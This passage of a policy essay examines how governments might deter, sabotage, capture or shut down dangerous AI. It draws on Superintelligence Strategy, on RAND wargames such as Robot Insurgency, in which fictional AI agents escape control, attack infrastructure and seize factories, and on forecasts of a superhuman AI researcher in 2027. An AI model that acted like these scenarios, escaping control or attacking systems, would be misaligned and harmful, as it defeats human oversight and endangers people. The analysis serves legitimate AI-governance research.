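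Recent experience supports Arnold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, follows American developers closely. In August 2026, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Then METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published estimates that implied a speed-up of about that size. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes this as very unexpected. Spies might have learned of the speed-up sooner, but officials relying on public evidence would have been surprised too.

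Rivals must also be able and willing to strike, and the threat has to be very reliable. Suppose a state values success at 100 and would lose 20 if rivals wrecked its data centres. It should go ahead unless it thinks they have more than an 83% chance of stopping it. If the chances that rivals notice the project, are able to disable it and dare to do so are 80% each, they will stop it only 51% of the time. Threatening a loss of 100 would lower the threshold to 50%, just enough to deter the project, but carrying out such a large threat could start a war. A state that feared losing control of its own AI would be easier to deter.

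It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, such as data centres that only run services for consumers. They worry most about fully automated AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to control. But developers can automate their research gradually, and the same chips can serve customers or run automated research. A state would have to sabotage a project because of what it might become, without a trigger as obvious as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing on an escalation ladder in advance and using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

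Misunderstandings would be dangerous under this system. In *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast from the American research organisation RAND, David Frelinger warns that states act unpredictably when they respond to expectations about future AI. His co-author, Karl Mueller, objects to treating the competition as a race that one state must win. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. A state confident that it could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack, or to seize a dangerous model itself.

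In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to adopt AI-enabled weapons, integrate AI carefully into military command and make advanced chips at home. They want to deter attempts to build superintelligence while states keep competing with less powerful AI. If the plan worked, governments would still have AI systems capable of surveillance and cyberattacks, and strong military reasons to keep improving them. The paper warns that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could use AI surveillance to create an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

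Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to be temporary. They expect states that want the benefits of more capable AI to accept inspections in return for a lower risk of sabotage. Sabotage would then have given states time to reach an agreement much like the ones Hendrycks and colleagues consider unrealistic today.

### What players chose in crisis exercises

Researchers have also asked officials and experts to act out an AI crisis. RAND runs two-hour games in which players usually play senior advisers to the US president. They receive a briefing, discuss what to recommend, and then learn that the situation has changed. Several games involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

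| Exercise | Sessions | Crisis | What players favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Uncontrolled AI agents spread through the world's computer networks | Shutting down infected systems, counterattacking and cooperating with China |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China begins a $200 billion AGI programme, then a US company says it has built AGI | Divided between countering China and seeking an understanding with it |
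| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A Chinese AI closes the security holes that US spies rely on, and cyberattacks follow | Many wanted sabotage, and some raised acquiring the AI |

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what a government would do about losing control of AI. It reports on four sessions of a game with 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts. The game began with a cyberattack on robots, vehicles, and power and water systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players did not know who was responsible. One week later in the game, they learned that AI agents were acting on their own, spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

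Every group wanted to shut down infected systems and attack the AI. They discussed options from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group also thought cooperation with China would be vital, and suggested setting up a private line of communication before any such crisis. Some players wanted to capture versions of the model, but Smith and colleagues mention capture only as a way to analyse the model, and report no proposal to keep the AI for American use.

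This supports the view that states would try to stop an AI that threatened them. However, the players had little to gain from capturing the AI, because it had already attacked the United States, nobody knew its goals, and it did not reply to messages. A test that made capture more tempting would give players an AI that had been useful for years and had only recently begun to disobey.

The players' reactions also depended on who they thought was responsible. They considered an attack by China an act of war that called for an assertive military response, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help quickly. They thought these responses were incompatible, and they could not identify the attacker at first. A government might therefore spend the most important days preparing to fight the country whose help it needed.

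In Cyber Surprise, the AI looked more like a rival's weapon. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article about the exercise, describes a fictional Chinese system called LING MAO that repaired software so quickly that American spies began to lose access to Chinese networks. Many players wanted to sabotage it, or to use their remaining access before it disappeared. Some suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model, even though they could not rule out that it had escaped its operators' control. This is the clearest sign in these exercises that players wanted to capture the AI, though the article does not report how many supported the operation.

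*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) suggests why officials might disagree. Players in the scenario who worried most about falling behind China recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Players who emphasised the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting lead also wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures. If officials did this in a real crisis, courts and legislators would have less chance to stop the government from capturing the AI.

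Governments might also want to control AI for domestic reasons. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games in which players repeatedly feared that a few AI companies could resist oversight and capture political processes. It recommends plans for dealing with dominant companies, up to emergency intervention. Such plans could protect democracy from a company, but a president could also use them to take over its AI.

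In the exercises, information control was mainly a foreign threat. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China used propaganda to exploit Americans' grievances about AI, then attacked AI infrastructure. Players concluded that the propaganda, though not very convincing, worked because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies. The scenario did not include the US government using AI to influence Americans.

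Other organisations have run exercises outside the United States. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a full-day exercise in 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister.

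No published exercise is known to have made players choose directly between keeping a dangerous AI for their government and shutting it down for everyone. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers another 26 games, but its stated purpose is to identify the preparations and plans players thought governments would need. Girven, who works on the RAND series, describes its goal as preparedness, not prediction. Players in a two-hour game also know that analysts are taking notes and no real power is at stake, so they may sound more cooperative than they would be in office.

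### How soon governments might have to choose

The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts leave governments very little time. All the contributing forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the member who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

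Lifland and colleagues based the change mainly on METR's report about Anthropic. They also extrapolated several trends. Most pointed to the second half of 2027, but researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028. The forecasts changed this much in three months and could change again, which is a reason for caution. Zvi Mowshowitz, who drew the lesson about capture from Mission: Impossible, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

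Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They do not think companies are on track to make such an AI follow human intentions. They also think China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the weights. If they are right, a US government that shut down an American model could not be sure the danger was over.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to adapt much more slowly. They argue that AI has advanced fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that the gap between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended work is growing. When they tested AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer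 Ramez Naam similarly argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress than forecasts of rapid progress imply.

The disagreement matters less for spying than for medicine or the economy. Slow organisations may delay AI's effects in those areas, but the NSA was using Mythos within weeks of its announcement. A spy agency can benefit from a better hacking tool without reorganising large institutions or winning over the public. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it harder for one government to keep the best AI to itself. They therefore want society to become more resilient to AI's harms rather than rely mainly on restricting access.

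If the choice comes in 2027, governments will probably have to use the powers they already have. The Biological Weapons Convention came more than two years after Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons, even though negotiators didn't have to agree on routine inspections. A treaty that tracked the world's AI chips would be much more complicated. Officials could order a shutdown, restrict exports or sabotage a rival within days, but no government would have any assurance that the others would stop too.

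More time would allow negotiators to design inspections and legislators to limit what officials may do with captured models. It would also allow armies and intelligence agencies to build AI further into their daily work, so each year they would lose more by shutting it down.
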